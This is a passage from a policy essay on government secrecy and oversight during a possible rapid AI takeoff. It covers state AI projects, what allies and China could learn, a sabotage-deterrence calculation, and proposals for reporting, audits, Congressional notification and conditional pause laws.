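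A government could keep AI development most secret by running the project itself. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner called it inevitable that the United States would ban private work on the most powerful AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. His model is the Manhattan Project, which shows how long a government can hide such a project from voters.

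### Security against consent

The case for state secrecy is strongest where publication would help someone steal or copy the technology. If a foreign power already has a model's weights, delaying the model's release achieves little. Governments have decades of experience with clearances and classified networks, which AI companies mostly lack. Classifying a hacking test also makes sense, because publishing it would show adversaries which attacks officials can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A state project could also end the race between American companies, which would make it easier to slow down.

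Hickok objects that the order leaves nobody able to oversee the people who do the checking. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's own auditors a role. Regulators of medicines and cars also handle trade secrets, but they publish their criteria, and courts and journalists can eventually examine their decisions.

The danger grows if the government wants the AI for itself. Winter and Bullock point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They note that a president might need those powers in a real emergency. In a secret takeoff, the same few officials would have both an emergency and the means to exploit it, and voters could not object because they would not know about it.

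Officials could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the pace of a company's research and keeping its methods secret. The same split would suit companies' own reports. De Mooy notes that the encryption key length that triggers a review under export rules has long been public, while the government's methods of assessing products stayed classified.

### What other governments would learn

Allies would depend mainly on Washington's goodwill. The British and American testing bodies have shared results and tested models together, which gives Britain a better view than most countries. An ally with no such arrangement might learn of an American takeoff from its own spies or the news. Hickok expects secret American reviews to make foreign governments less willing to rely on American AI, since few would trust the NSA to certify it for them.

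China has more reason to look and would probably learn more, but it would have trouble knowing what to believe. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to help companies mislead foreign spies as well as track them. Misleading them could protect a real breakthrough, but it would make an honest American denial less credible.

Suspicion alone could therefore be dangerous. Suppose a rival state thinks there is a probability *p* that a takeoff is under way, expects to lose *L* if it succeeds, and could stop it by sabotage at a cost *C*, which includes the risk of retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when:

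*p* × *L* > *C*

If a rival state would lose ten times as much from a takeoff as from attacking to stop it, it has reason to attack once it is a little more than 10% sure that a takeoff is under way. One fairly good signal can raise its estimate from 5% to 14%, so it could attack a data centre where nothing unusual was happening. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing for AI dominance. This deterrence works only if each side can tell whether the other is racing.

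Mistaken estimates have driven arms races before. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States, but John F. Kennedy's government still built hundreds more American missiles. A software explosion would not show up in satellite photographs. The Institute for Progress proposes that the United States and China use their existing AI talks to agree on guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to check each other's claims. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help.

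### Building the power before using it

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to see what is happening and to act if they have to. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows quite how, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building a competent government takes years. If all four assumptions are true, a government that waits for clear evidence will start building that ability too late.

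The proposed reforms would begin with confidential reports to a federal agency, public disclosure of less sensitive facts, and protection for whistleblowers. Independent audits would follow. Governments would also pay for much better staff, test models themselves, help companies guard their secrets, and let regulators update legal definitions as the technology changes. Little of this would slow a company down. For example, a proposed federal reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

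The "radical" part is the spending, which they think should be almost unlimited. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth its cost. At those odds, CAISSI's recommended $84 million would break even if success were worth about $1.7 billion, far less than the damage a badly handled takeoff could do.

The main objection is that officials who gain the power to regulate AI may use it too early or against political enemies. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, and suggest limiting governments to AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

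Their reply is reasonable about reports and testing, but events in 2026 exposed a weakness in it. The Commerce Department's centre had built up some ability to test models and tell the public about them, and officials ended the public reporting with an instruction. When this capacity depends on a president's goodwill, the president can learn more about the models while everyone else learns less. Congress would need to put into law a duty to publish and a duty to inform its own members. The AI Incident Reporting Act would partly establish the second duty by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees of serious incidents.

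Without emergency powers, Congress could easily spend an entire hard takeoff debating what to do. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. They mention a possible solution, a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could decide now that if independent tests confirmed a tenfold acceleration, the company would have to pause its automated research for 30 days and the government would have to announce the pause. The power would expire unless Congress renewed it. The threshold would probably be wrong, since nobody has yet seen a takeoff, but Congress could correct it beforehand more easily than it could write a new law in those 30 days.
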